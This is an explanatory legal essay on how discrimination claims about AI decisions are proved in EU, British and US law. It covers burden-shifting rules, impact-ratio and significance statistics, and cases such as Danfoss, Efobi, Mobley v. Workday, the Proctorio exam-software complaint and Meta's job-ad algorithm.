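# What evidence could a deployer offer to legally justify an AI system's decision?

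## How a discrimination claim about an AI decision works

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, public bodies and businesses to treat people worse because of characteristics such as sex, race, age, disability or religion. It also restricts rules that look neutral but disadvantage one of these groups. Legislators wrote most of it with human decision-makers in mind, but it applies equally when an organisation uses software to rank job applicants, score borrowers or pick out benefit claims for a fraud check as part of a decision. A person rejected by such a system can go to a court or tribunal, and the organisation may then have to prove something about how the system behaves, which can be hard. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law on discrimination at work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving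 Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

An AI decision usually involves two organisations. The deployer, such as an employer, bank or university, uses the system to make or support decisions about people. The vendor, known as the "provider" in the EU's 2024 AI Act, builds or supplies the system. An organisation that builds its own system is both. Equality duties attach to roles such as employer, landlord or seller of services, so the deployer normally has to answer the claim, even where the vendor chose the training data and knows far more about the model.

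The European Commission's 2022 draft AI liability directive would have helped claimants by letting courts order vendors and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and by creating a presumption against those who refused. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025 (Xenidis, 2025, *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*). A claim about an AI decision therefore works mostly the same way as a claim about a human decision.

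In an invented example, an employer screens CVs with a language model, an AI system that processes and produces text. Of the 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, 300 men and 200 women pass.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and the EU's Gender Equality Directive of 2006 defines both for sex. Direct discrimination occurs when a person is treated less favourably on grounds of sex than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage. The practice is still lawful if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and it is a suitable and necessary way to pursue that aim. British law follows the same scheme. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment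 for direct discrimination and disparate impact for indirect discrimination, but the comparison in *Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025) shows that the match is loose.

An AI system can discriminate directly even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an employer's managers often passed over applicants who mentioned a pregnancy, and a model trained on their decisions now gives such CVs a lower score. British courts treat a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic as if it were the characteristic itself. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) gives pregnancy as an example, along with a state retirement age that differed for men and women. Deleting the "sex" field from the data would therefore not protect this employer, and neither would good intentions. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court found that a Jewish school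 in London had directly discriminated on grounds of race because its admissions rule depended on the descent of the child's mother. Lord Phillips explained that a decision made on an inherently racial ground is direct discrimination, however worthy the motive.

The pregnancy case is easy, but it is much less clear that a court would find direct discrimination if a model had learned a slight preference for men from hundreds of ordinary CV features, none of which corresponds exactly to sex. Kelly-Lyth lists two possible routes to such a finding, algorithms that are inherently discriminatory and algorithms that automate somebody's subjective bias, and puts a question mark after each. The claim would be harder to make in the United States, where disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the protected characteristic, and lawyers still dispute whether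 implicit bias can be enough. An American claimant would have to argue that a pattern the model learned from data, and that no one chose, amounts to intention.

Indirect discrimination can occur when a rule applies to everyone but disadvantages one group more than another. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop manager who sets a minimum height for all staff so that everyone can reach the high shelves. This shuts out more women than men. A CV screener might similarly award points for an unbroken work history. Women more often interrupt their careers to look after children, so more women lose the points, although neither the employer nor the vendor had women in mind. The claimant need not show that every woman did worse and, under British law, need not explain why women as a group did worse.

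Both kinds depend on a protected characteristic, and many unfair decisions don't involve one. If a lender's model rejects an applicant for owning an Android phone but would have accepted an iPhone owner, the lender may be penalising people for spending less on a handset. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that this would be lawful in Britain, because neither income nor poverty is a protected characteristic.

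### Why a deployer can rarely justify direct discrimination

An employer may be able to justify indirect discrimination, but can rarely justify direct discrimination. In the school case, Lady Hale said of direct discrimination that "the law admits of no defence", however benign the motives. British law does make some exceptions. The main one in employment covers jobs that require a particular characteristic, as when a women's refuge recruits a female counsellor. An employer can also sometimes justify direct age discrimination, and lenders and insurers may use age to price risk. None of these exceptions covers an employer whose CV screener marks women down for ordinary office jobs.

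Statistical accuracy does not help either, which matters for AI systems because people build them to find accurate patterns. European insurers used to charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. The EU's Court of Justice ended the practice from 2012 without needing to find the data wrong. Direct discrimination includes less favourable treatment because of sex even where the sexes differ in risk, so insurers had to look for information closer to the risk itself. By the same reasoning, an employer cannot justify a model that marks women down for being women by proving that women with a certain profile do leave the job sooner.

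The deployer can then only deny that it discriminated. To do so, it has to show that neither sex nor an exact stand-in for sex was the reason for the result, or that a man in a comparable situation would have fared no better.

### The order of a claim

The claimant must first establish a prima facie case, meaning facts that call for an answer from the defendant. Under section 136 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010*, if a court could find discrimination from those facts "in the absence of any other explanation", it must do so unless the defendant shows that there was none. The official notes to the Act give the example of a man of Chinese ethnic origin who applies for promotion and is not interviewed, while less experienced and less qualified white colleagues are. Once he has brought enough evidence that this was because of his ethnic origin, his employer has to prove that the decision was not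 discriminatory.

In the CV case, a rejected woman who alleges indirect discrimination would identify the practice (screening with this model), the group (women) and the disadvantage (women's lower pass rate). American and European courts differ on how large the gap in pass rates must be before the employer has to answer the claim.

The deployer can then dispute the claimant's facts, for instance by showing that the figures are wrong or that the comparison is unfair. Against a claim of indirect discrimination, it can also accept the disadvantage and defend the practice. The American defence is business necessity. The statute, as quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), requires the practice to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The European and British defence is objective justification, which requires the practice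 to be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Finally, the court considers whether the deployer could have reached its goal with less harm to the group. In the United States this is a separate stage, at which an employer that has proved business necessity can still lose if the claimant shows that it refuses to adopt an available practice that serves its needs with less disparate impact. European and British courts consider the question as part of proportionality, since a measure is hardly necessary if a less harmful one would have achieved the same goal. The alternative need not be another model, and Sargeant and Magnusson caution that the search for a less discriminatory algorithm should not exclude the option of using no algorithm.

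### Who has to convince the court

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court on that point, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

When an AI system is opaque, the evidence about why it made a decision may be evenly balanced. Suppose the employer's expert testifies that the CV model responds to experience, the claimant's expert testifies that it responds to signs of sex, and the judge cannot decide between them. In an American disparate-treatment case, the employer wins because it only had to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, while the claimant had to prove that the real reason was sex. In a British direct-discrimination case where the burden of proof has shifted to the employer, the employer loses on the same evidence.

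| Claim, after a prima facie case | What the deployer has to do | Who loses if the evidence is even |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Produce evidence of a legitimate reason | Claimant |
| US disparate impact: business necessity | Prove the defence | Deployer |
| US disparate impact: alternative practice | Answer the claimant's proposal | Claimant |
| EU and British direct discrimination | Prove that it did not discriminate | Deployer |
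| EU and British indirect discrimination | Disprove the disadvantage or prove the justification | Deployer |

The American rule on disparate treatment goes back to *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision. In October 2026 the Court declined to revisit it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*. The employer's legitimate reason works more as a denial of disparate treatment than as an excuse for it, though Sargeant and Magnusson describe it as an excuse. An employer who says it rejected a woman for lack of experience is saying that it did not reject her for her sex.

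The rule on disparate impact has been less stable. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the employer had only to produce evidence of a business justification, and that the burden of persuasion stayed with the workers suing it. Congress replaced that rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires employers to prove business necessity.

In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose, while claimants must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative. This would lower the employer's burden and return claimants to a position close to the one they had after *Wards Cove*. But *DOJ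 Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that the opinion does not change the statute and that private claimants can still sue. The Justice Department and the EEOC dropped the theory after a presidential order in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), so an American deployer is now more likely to face a disparate-impact claim from a rejected applicant than from a federal agency.

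### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Disputes about an AI decision tend to mix three questions: why the system rejected this person, whether it disadvantages a group, and whether the deployer is justified in using it. Evidence that answers one can be nearly useless for answering the others.

A direct-discrimination claim requires a causal link between the worse treatment and the protected characteristic, so the central question is why this particular person was rejected. The useful evidence concerns that individual decision: the CV as the model received it, the instructions, the score, and whether the score changes when someone reruns the CV with only the signs of sex changed. A general description of the system is a poor substitute. Xenidis describes an Austrian woman who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, although the information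 she later received about her score indicated that her credit was very good.

An indirect-discrimination claim concerns whether a practice causes a group disadvantage, so the parties need the system's outcomes for whole groups, across many decisions. Researchers who studied a prototype that the Austrian employment agency had built to predict jobseekers' prospects found that it discriminated against single mothers and people with a migration background, among others. They could not have established this from one jobseeker's file. However, group outcomes, such as the figures for the 300 men and 200 women, do not show why any particular woman failed.

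Whether an AI system's use of data is justified depends on the purpose. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of postcodes, which can correlate with race. An insurer that covers homes against flooding has good reason to use them, because they carry information about terrain and past floods, but a university choosing its students does not. The answer would differ even if the model, the data and the gap between groups were the same in both cases. The deployer therefore needs evidence of its aim and of how well the system serves it, such as a validation study, which tests whether a score predicts what the deployer uses it to predict.

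A deployer can easily offer evidence that answers one discrimination claim but not another. Suppose an employer truthfully explains that its AI system rejected a woman because her CV showed a two-year gap. That may defeat her claim of direct discrimination, but it also identifies a criterion that may put women at a disadvantage, and the employer has not yet given a reason for using it.

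## What shifts the burden of proof to the deployer

A rejected applicant usually knows very little about the system that rejected her, so whether she can win depends largely on how much she must prove before the burden shifts to the deployer. The leading American and European decisions require her to show more than that the system is opaque.

### The European rule

Three EU directives shift the burden of proof in almost the same words. Directive 2000/43 covers race and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, and Directive 2006/54 is the Gender Equality Directive. *Distribution of Burden of Proof in EU Antidiscrimination Law* (Selanec, 2026) quotes the 2006 version in full. Under that version, the claimant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The respondent must then prove that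 it did not breach the principle of equal treatment.

Mealha (2026), in *Proving discrimination*, divides the claimant's task into showing a protected characteristic, less favourable treatment or effects, and an apparent causal link between the two. A woman rejected by the CV screener can easily prove the first, and her rejection is some evidence of the second, but the link is hard to show. Ringelheim notes in *The burden of proof in anti-discrimination proceedings* that discrimination often leaves no material traces. An AI system may leave many, such as scores and logs, but these are stored on the employer's or the vendor's servers.

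The EU's Court of Justice developed the rule before any directive contained it. In the 1980s a Danish union challenged pay at Danfoss, a manufacturer that gave everyone in a grade the same basic wage and then added individual supplements, which employees could not tell how the company had calculated. The union's figures for 157 workers showed that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. In 1989 the Court held that an employer whose pay system totally lacks transparency must prove that it does not discriminate, once a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. *Why the shift in the burden of proof is essential* (2026), by the Maltese National Commission for the Promotion of Equality, explains that the burden shifted because only the employer had the information about the pay structure and the criteria.

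Danfoss is the closest precedent for an opaque AI system. For the burden to shift under Danfoss, the system must be opaque and there must be a gap between the groups. In the CV example, the difference between the 300 men and 200 women who passed would correspond to the pay gap in Danfoss.

The Court also scrutinized Danfoss's criteria, one of which was flexibility. It reasoned that if flexibility meant the quality of someone's work, and women systematically scored lower on it, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. An employer whose model gives women lower marks for "job fit" could expect a similar response.

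### Claimants without data

Danfoss helps a claimant who already has figures for the group, but Galina Meister had none. She was born in Russia in 1961, held a degree in systems engineering, and applied twice to a German company seeking an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked the German courts to order the company to hand over the file of the person it had hired.

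*Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, held that EU law gave Meister no right to that file. The Court had reached the same conclusion a year earlier in the case of Kelly, who wanted to see the qualifications of the women an Irish university had admitted ahead of him. In *Meister*, however, it added that an employer's refusal to give any access to information may be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company had not interviewed Meister even though it did not dispute her expertise. When the case went back to Germany, the refusal was a factor but was not enough for her to win, and the Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013.

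The third case concerned statistics that a claimant could not obtain. Schuch-Ghannadan, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, challenged an Austrian law that let universities keep part-time staff on fixed-term contracts for longer than full-time staff. More women than men work part time, so she argued that the law discriminated indirectly against women. The Austrian court asked whether she had to produce figures for the staff the law affected. In 2019 the Court of Justice answered that she could rely on general statistics about the national labour market if more precise data were unavailable or hard to obtain.

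This would help a woman who knows that the CV screener awards points for an unbroken work history, because she could use national figures on career breaks without needing the employer's own data. But if the model combines hundreds of features in ways that nobody has described to her, she can't use general statistics this way because she doesn't know which criterion to apply them to.

A person may not suspect that an AI system has treated her worse than others. Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at Liège who examined AI recruitment in 2025, notes that the claimants in the leading cases all knew they had been treated worse, and argues that the directives rest on the assumption that claimants know this. In one of his examples, a bank's credit-scoring system relies on where applicants live and so favours people from mostly white areas. Even if a rejected applicant obtained the list of approved loans,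 she would not know whom to compare herself with, because the list would not show that residence was the criterion or that it correlates with ethnicity.

### Britain: silence is not enough

British tribunals apply the burden-shifting rule in section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010*. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered how far an employer's failure to give evidence helps a claimant under that rule. Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria, had qualifications in computing and applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs within Royal Mail, mostly in IT. Royal Mail called witnesses who knew its recruitment process, but none of the people who had rejected him, and it gave no evidence of who had got the jobs.

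Efobi argued that the tribunal should have drawn conclusions from these gaps. The Supreme Court disagreed. A tribunal may draw an adverse inference from a missing witness if common sense supports it, but it has no duty to. In deciding, it should consider whether the witness was available and what the witness could have added. The inference would not have helped Efobi much anyway, because even if the tribunal had assumed that the successful candidates were of another race, it still had no evidence that he was at least as well qualified as they were.

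An employer that sends a human-resources manager to the hearing but nobody who can explain the model is in much the same position as Royal Mail. It takes a risk, but the burden does not shift automatically. A woman alleging direct discrimination still needs facts that point to sex as the reason, such as a man with a similar or weaker CV who passed. The Supreme Court also held that the tribunal considers all the evidence, not only the claimant's, when it decides whether the burden has shifted, so the employer can prevent the shift by proving that her facts are wrong.

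Section 136 started as the British version of the EU rule, and EU law still affects how courts interpret it in old disputes. In May 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who had sued a bank in France in 2013 under an employment contract governed by British law. EAPIL's *CJEU Rules on Interpretation of Foreign Law Implementing EU law* (2026) reports that the Court held that the 2006 directive still applied to her case and that French judges had to interpret the British statute in line with it. For new claims, British tribunals follow *Efobi*.

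Not every legal system shifts the burden of proof. Australian claimants typically have to prove the whole case (Blackham, 2025, *Proving Discrimination*).

### The United States: two different burdens

In an American disparate-treatment case, the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant throughout. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, she must first show that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied for a job for which she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that it kept looking for people with her qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court called this a burden of production. The reason must be specific enough for the claimant to answer, but the employer need not persuade the court that it was the real one. The claimant must then prove that the stated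 reason was a pretext for discrimination.

The employer in the CV example could say that it rejected the claimant because her score fell below the cut-off. This reason is thin because it does not explain the score, and she could object that it gives her nothing to rebut. But if the court accepts it, she must prove that her sex was the reason for a score that neither side may be able to explain. *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* (Creel and Rynarzewska, 2026) describes the standard defence as some version of good-faith reliance, in which the employer says it did not know that the tool was biased.

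Creel and Rynarzewska also explain why that defence might fail. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer intentional discrimination from that disbelief combined with the prima facie case. They expect juries to be sceptical because more than eight in ten American adults say in polls that they are concerned about bias in AI hiring decisions. The AI hiring lawsuits they describe do not test this prediction, because they had either settled or were still pending.

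Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US federal statute on employment discrimination, requires the claimant to demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. If she succeeds, the employer must demonstrate business necessity. For both sides, the statute defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. An American claimant therefore has to prove the impact and its cause, whereas a claimant under the EU directives need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination.

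The words "particular employment practice" can be a problem for a claimant when a hiring process has several stages. If the employer uses a CV model, then a video interview and then a manager's judgment, she cannot just point to the small number of women hired. She has to show which stage caused the gap. Title VII makes an exception where the elements of the process cannot be separated for analysis, and a court may then treat the whole process as one practice. A model that blends hundreds of features into one score may well qualify for that exception, if a court does not already regard the model as a single practice. In either case, she would not have to identify the feature that caused the disparity.

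*Mobley v. Workday*, the most prominent American lawsuit over AI hiring, had not yet reached this question in mid-2026. Mobley, a Black man over forty, applied to more than a hundred positions through the software company Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, often within hours. A federal court let the claims go ahead because the allegations, if true, could amount to discrimination. Mobley still has to establish a prima facie case, which will take evidence of how the platform affected whole groups of applicants.

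### What the CV figures show

In the CV example, 30% of the men and 20% of the women passed. The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher:

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

Under guidelines they issued in 1978, American agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. With 30% of men passing, at least 24% of women, or 240, would have had to pass to reach that ratio, which is 40 more than the screener passed.

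The impact ratio measures how large the gap is, but not whether it could be an accident. For that, statisticians use a significance test. It starts by supposing that men and women had the same chance of passing. The best estimate of that chance is the overall pass rate, 500 out of 2,000 or 0.25. The standard error, a measure of how far the gap between two groups of this size would typically stray from zero by luck, is then

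√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0194

The actual gap is 0.10, which is about 5.2 standard errors. If the chances were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in four million times.

The two figures can disagree, as they do if the same employer has far fewer or far more applicants.

| Men and women applying | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
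|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of each | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 of each | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 of each | 30,000 (30%) | 29,000 (29%) | 0.97 | 4.9 |

With ten applicants of each sex, the ratio is as low as before, but one different decision would have removed the gap. With 100,000, luck is a very poor explanation for a gap of one percentage point, even though the ratio is well above 0.8. The last row matters for AI because a large employer or lender can run one model on so many people that almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

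American law does not treat either figure as a fixed threshold. Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on few people. The guidelines are agency guidance rather than a statute, and the Justice Department now considers the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court remarked that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that it arose by chance. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), four justices declined to make any such number a rule for disparate-impact cases.

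Neither figure shows what caused the gap. Suppose the employer was filling two posts, one easier to get than the other.

| Post | Men passing | Women passing | Pass rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| First post | 280 of 800 | 140 of 400 | 35% |
| Second post | 20 of 200 | 60 of 600 | 10% |

The totals are still 300 men and 200 women out of 1,000 each. But men and women passed at the same rate within each post, and the whole gap arises because more women applied for the post that was harder to get. On these facts, the employer would have a good argument that the claimant compared the wrong groups. That argument would not work for every variable, though. If the employer divided applicants by whether they had taken a career break, the gap might also vanish, but only because the career break was how the screener disadvantaged women.

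European courts rely even less on a formula. According to Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms, the Court of Justice ruled in a 2024 case on overtime pay that a national court may consider, among other things, statistics on how many women and men a rule disadvantages. In its judgments, the Court refers to a significant or considerable difference without giving a number. Mealha also lists *Seymour-Smith* (1999), in which the Court held that a smaller but persistent difference could be enough. The case concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, an impact ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that this was a considerable difference. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, although they held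 that the government had justified the rule.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) reviews the European case law and finds no consistent measure of disparity. Judges decided case by case which groups to compare, which evidence to use and how large a gap mattered. The paper proposes conditional demographic disparity, a statistic that compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted among otherwise similar people. In the CV example, women make up 53% of the rejected applicants and 40% of the accepted ones, and the disparity disappears once the figures are split by post. The statistic would give courts a consistent starting point, but they would still have to decide how much disparity is too much and which people count as similar. A European employer therefore cannot make its screener legally safe just by keeping the impact ratio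 above 0.8.

### A company that did not explain its algorithm

The food-delivery company Deliveroo ranked its Italian riders by reliability and participation, and higher-ranked riders could book shifts first. Riders who cancelled late or failed to show up lost points, whatever their reason. Local branches of the CGIL, an Italian trade union federation, sued. Mezei and Träger's *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU* reports that on 31 December 2020 the Bologna labour court ruled the ranking unlawful because it marked down riders who were absent for a protected reason, such as a strike, an illness or the care of a child.

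The unions did not have the code, but they knew the rule because the riders worked under it. Under that rule, a rider who joined a strike at short notice would lose points. The court presumed indirect discrimination from this, without requiring statistics on how many strikers had dropped in the ranking. Deliveroo then had to rebut the presumption, but it neither described nor proved how the algorithm calculated the rankings, and the court held that against it. The company also could not claim that the system was unable to consider riders' reasons, because it had corrected scores in a few situations, such as a fault in the platform.

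So the part of the system that the riders understood shifted the burden of proof to Deliveroo, and the algorithm's opacity counted against the company only after that.

### Whether opacity alone should shift the burden

Some of the reasoning in these cases points towards a simpler rule. A deployer that uses a system nobody can explain would have to prove that the system does not discriminate, even if the claimant has not found a gap.

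The main argument for this rule is that the present one can fail where people most need it. *The burden of proof in EU anti-discrimination law* (2026) starts from the premise that the right to equal treatment would be largely illusory if victims had to bear the full burden of proof. Mezei and Träger think opacity may already have this effect, since claimants cannot realistically obtain the training data or the model. The problem is likely to be worst in continental Europe. Latraverse (2026) traces the directives to a model from common-law countries, where court procedure gives claimants access to the other side's evidence. Civil-law countries adopted the burden-shifting rule without that procedure. The deployer chose the system and could have bought one it could explain, but it has little reason to do so if opacity does not hurt its case in court.

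One objection is that opacity is not evidence of discrimination. An inscrutable model may treat men and women alike, and transparency does not stop a model from marking women down. Human decisions are opaque too, and a rejected candidate cannot shift the burden merely by saying that she does not know what the interviewer was thinking. If opacity alone shifted the burden, every rejected applicant could demand that the employer disprove discrimination by sex, race, age, religion and disability, even if all these groups had passed at the same rate. Mealha cites the 2012 opinion of Advocate General Kokott, an adviser to the Court of Justice, that the rules should keep a fair balance between the parties and that they modify the victim's burden without removing it. The National Commission for the Promotion of Equality defends the existing rule on the ground that it does not presume guilt. That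 defence would be harder to make if a claimant had to show only that she did not understand the system.

The objections seem stronger the more often claimants can find some other fact, and for AI systems they sometimes can. In the Dutch Proctorio case, over software that monitored students during exams, a student's own trouble with the software and published research on face detection were enough to shift the burden. Mezei and Träger describe a British Uber Eats courier whom the app repeatedly locked out. He relied on the higher error rates of facial recognition for some racial groups. His claim was allowed to proceed, but the company settled it in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether his evidence shifted the burden. Such research exists for face recognition because many people use similar products, but it will seldom exist for one employer's CV screener.

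When a model is opaque, the deployer's own pass rates are the better evidence. An employer may be honestly unable to explain its model, but if it has recorded applicants' sex, it can count in an afternoon how many men and women passed. If it refuses to produce that count, the most likely explanation is that the count would hurt its case. Under *Meister*, a court may give weight to such a refusal, and under *Efobi*, a tribunal may draw an inference from it. Courts could use these powers more readily against a deployer that withholds simple figures, without presuming that every opaque system discriminates.

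## Evidence that no discrimination took place

Once the burden of proof has shifted, a European deployer that denies discriminating must prove that it did not. Few European courts have weighed such evidence about an AI system. The best examples come from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a state-funded body whose opinions resemble court judgments but are only advisory.

### The Proctorio case

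In the 2020/21 academic year, Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam held most of its exams online because of the pandemic. Students had to install Proctorio, anti-cheating software that ran a face-detection algorithm on webcam images to check that someone was there. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, kept getting the messages "face not found" and "room too dark". Several times the software shut her out of the questions during an exam and she had to log in again. According to DutchNews.nl's *Cheating algorithm did not discriminate against black student* (2023), the software worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face.

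Pocornie's trouble with the software, together with research showing that face detection works less well on darker skin, had shifted the burden of proof to the university. The university's first answer was weak. It had asked the vendor, which denied that the software discriminated and cited a study by an outside party. It had also checked its log data and concluded that Pocornie had not had exceptional difficulty logging in or an exceptional number of restarts.

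The Institute's press release of December 2022, reproduced in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), explains why this was not enough. The vendor's study was not public, so nobody could check it. The log data were incomplete and lacked a proper comparison between Pocornie and other students. Erasmus Magazine reports that the university had given no information about how long other students took on average to log in. A four-minute login could point to bad luck or discrimination if most students needed one minute, but would be normal if most needed five. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

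In October 2023 the Institute concluded that the university had rebutted the presumption. This time the university compared Pocornie's login data with those of students who took the same exam. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) mentions a statistical report by one of the university's own professors. The Institute accepted that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students. In one exam she had taken longer to get through the checks and had to restart, but the Institute attributed this to causes unrelated to her skin colour, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*, 2023).

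The university therefore won by offering a comparison with people in the same position and another explanation for the remaining problems. It did not have to show how well the software detects dark-skinned faces in general.

This evidence may not have proved as much as the Institute thought. A comparison with other students can show that Pocornie fared no worse than they did, but she might still have fared better with lighter skin. If she had a better webcam than most, for example, an average login time could hide a real disadvantage. The logs may also understate her trouble, because they would record that she logged in but not that she had a lamp shining in her face. Glasses are not clearly a separate cause either. A detector that works less well on dark skin may still detect a face until the person also puts on glasses, in which case both contributed to the failure.

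The Institute confined its opinion to Pocornie's case. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) quotes its remark that it is "entirely possible" that Proctorio or similar software could discriminate in a different situation. The Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, objected that the Institute had avoided the general question despite overwhelming scientific evidence. But that evidence concerned face detection in general, and the complaint was about what had happened to one student. General research can raise a presumption of discrimination when the claimant has nothing better, and more specific data can then rebut it. The university's success is therefore very weak evidence about whether the software would discriminate against another dark-skinned student, whose case would need a new comparison.

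Pocornie won on another point. The university took seven months to deal with her complaint, and its student ombudsman neither handled it nor referred her to someone who would. Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the Institute regarded the delay as racial discrimination. The university apologised. The Institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software for discrimination beforehand, because it had acted under the pressure of the pandemic and relied on Proctorio's information. An employer that buys a CV screener without such pressure could hardly count on the same leniency.

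### Meta's job advertisements

Sixteen months later, the Institute was stricter with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann had complained about the algorithm that decides which users see a job advertisement, so Meta could not answer with data about one person.

Global Witness had tested the algorithm by placing advertisements for real jobs, as it explains in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). It asked Facebook only to show them to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and chose the setting that favours users likely to click, without expressing a preference for men or women. The complaint reported that 97% of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist were women and 96% of those who saw one for a mechanic were men, according to a summary by the claimants'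 law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira (*Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*). Ekklesia reports that, also in the Netherlands, 79% of those who saw an advertisement for a chef were men.

These gaps were large enough for the Institute to presume indirect discrimination without a fine statistical argument. The experiment had also ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation, that employers had asked for an audience of one sex. Meta's main public response was that it did not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender, but the test advertisements were not targeted by gender either, and they still reached very different audiences.

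In the proceedings over Facebook's job ads, Meta acknowledged that gender "can be part of the algorithm" and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping, according to the February 2025 opinion quoted in Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes how this could happen. The algorithm learns from clicks, so if women click more often on receptionist job ads, it shows more of them to women, and men get fewer chances to click.

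The Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to take measures against it, and that Meta had not shown that it had done so. A company in that position needs figures on who saw which advertisements and a record of what it did in response. Meta had agreed to produce something similar in the United States when it settled a housing-discrimination lawsuit brought by the Justice Department. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the resulting system, which continuously compares an advertisement's actual audience with its eligible audience. If men make up too large a share, the system changes its bids to reach fewer men or more women. So Meta could hardly have argued that monitoring was impossible.

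The Institute's finding of indirect discrimination, which left Meta free to attempt a justification, is puzzling. If gender was an input to the algorithm, and a woman saw fewer advertisements for mechanic jobs because of it, the claimants might have alleged direct discrimination. In October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also called the discrimination indirect, although Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the watchdog found the system treats users differently because of their gender.

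### "We never gave the system the characteristic"

Deployers often argue that a system cannot discriminate by sex or race because it never receives that information. This argument partly succeeded for Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 monthly active users. Some users had told Breeze that they saw too little ethnic diversity among their suggested matches, and it began to suspect that its algorithm was showing dark-skinned users less often. Breeze was not facing a complaint when it asked the Institute whether it could correct this.

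de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, set out the reasoning. Breeze did not ask users for their ethnicity, and the matching algorithm had no access to their photographs. It worked from the text of their profiles and from who had liked whom. The Institute concluded in September 2023 that Breeze did not discriminate directly. It did find indirect discrimination. Most users were light-skinned, and Breeze believed that many people prefer to date within their own ethnic group, so dark-skinned users would get fewer likes. The algorithm favoured profiles that were likely to produce a match, and would therefore show theirs less often. Breeze had offered no justification, so the Institute told it that it was not merely allowed to correct the algorithm but had to.

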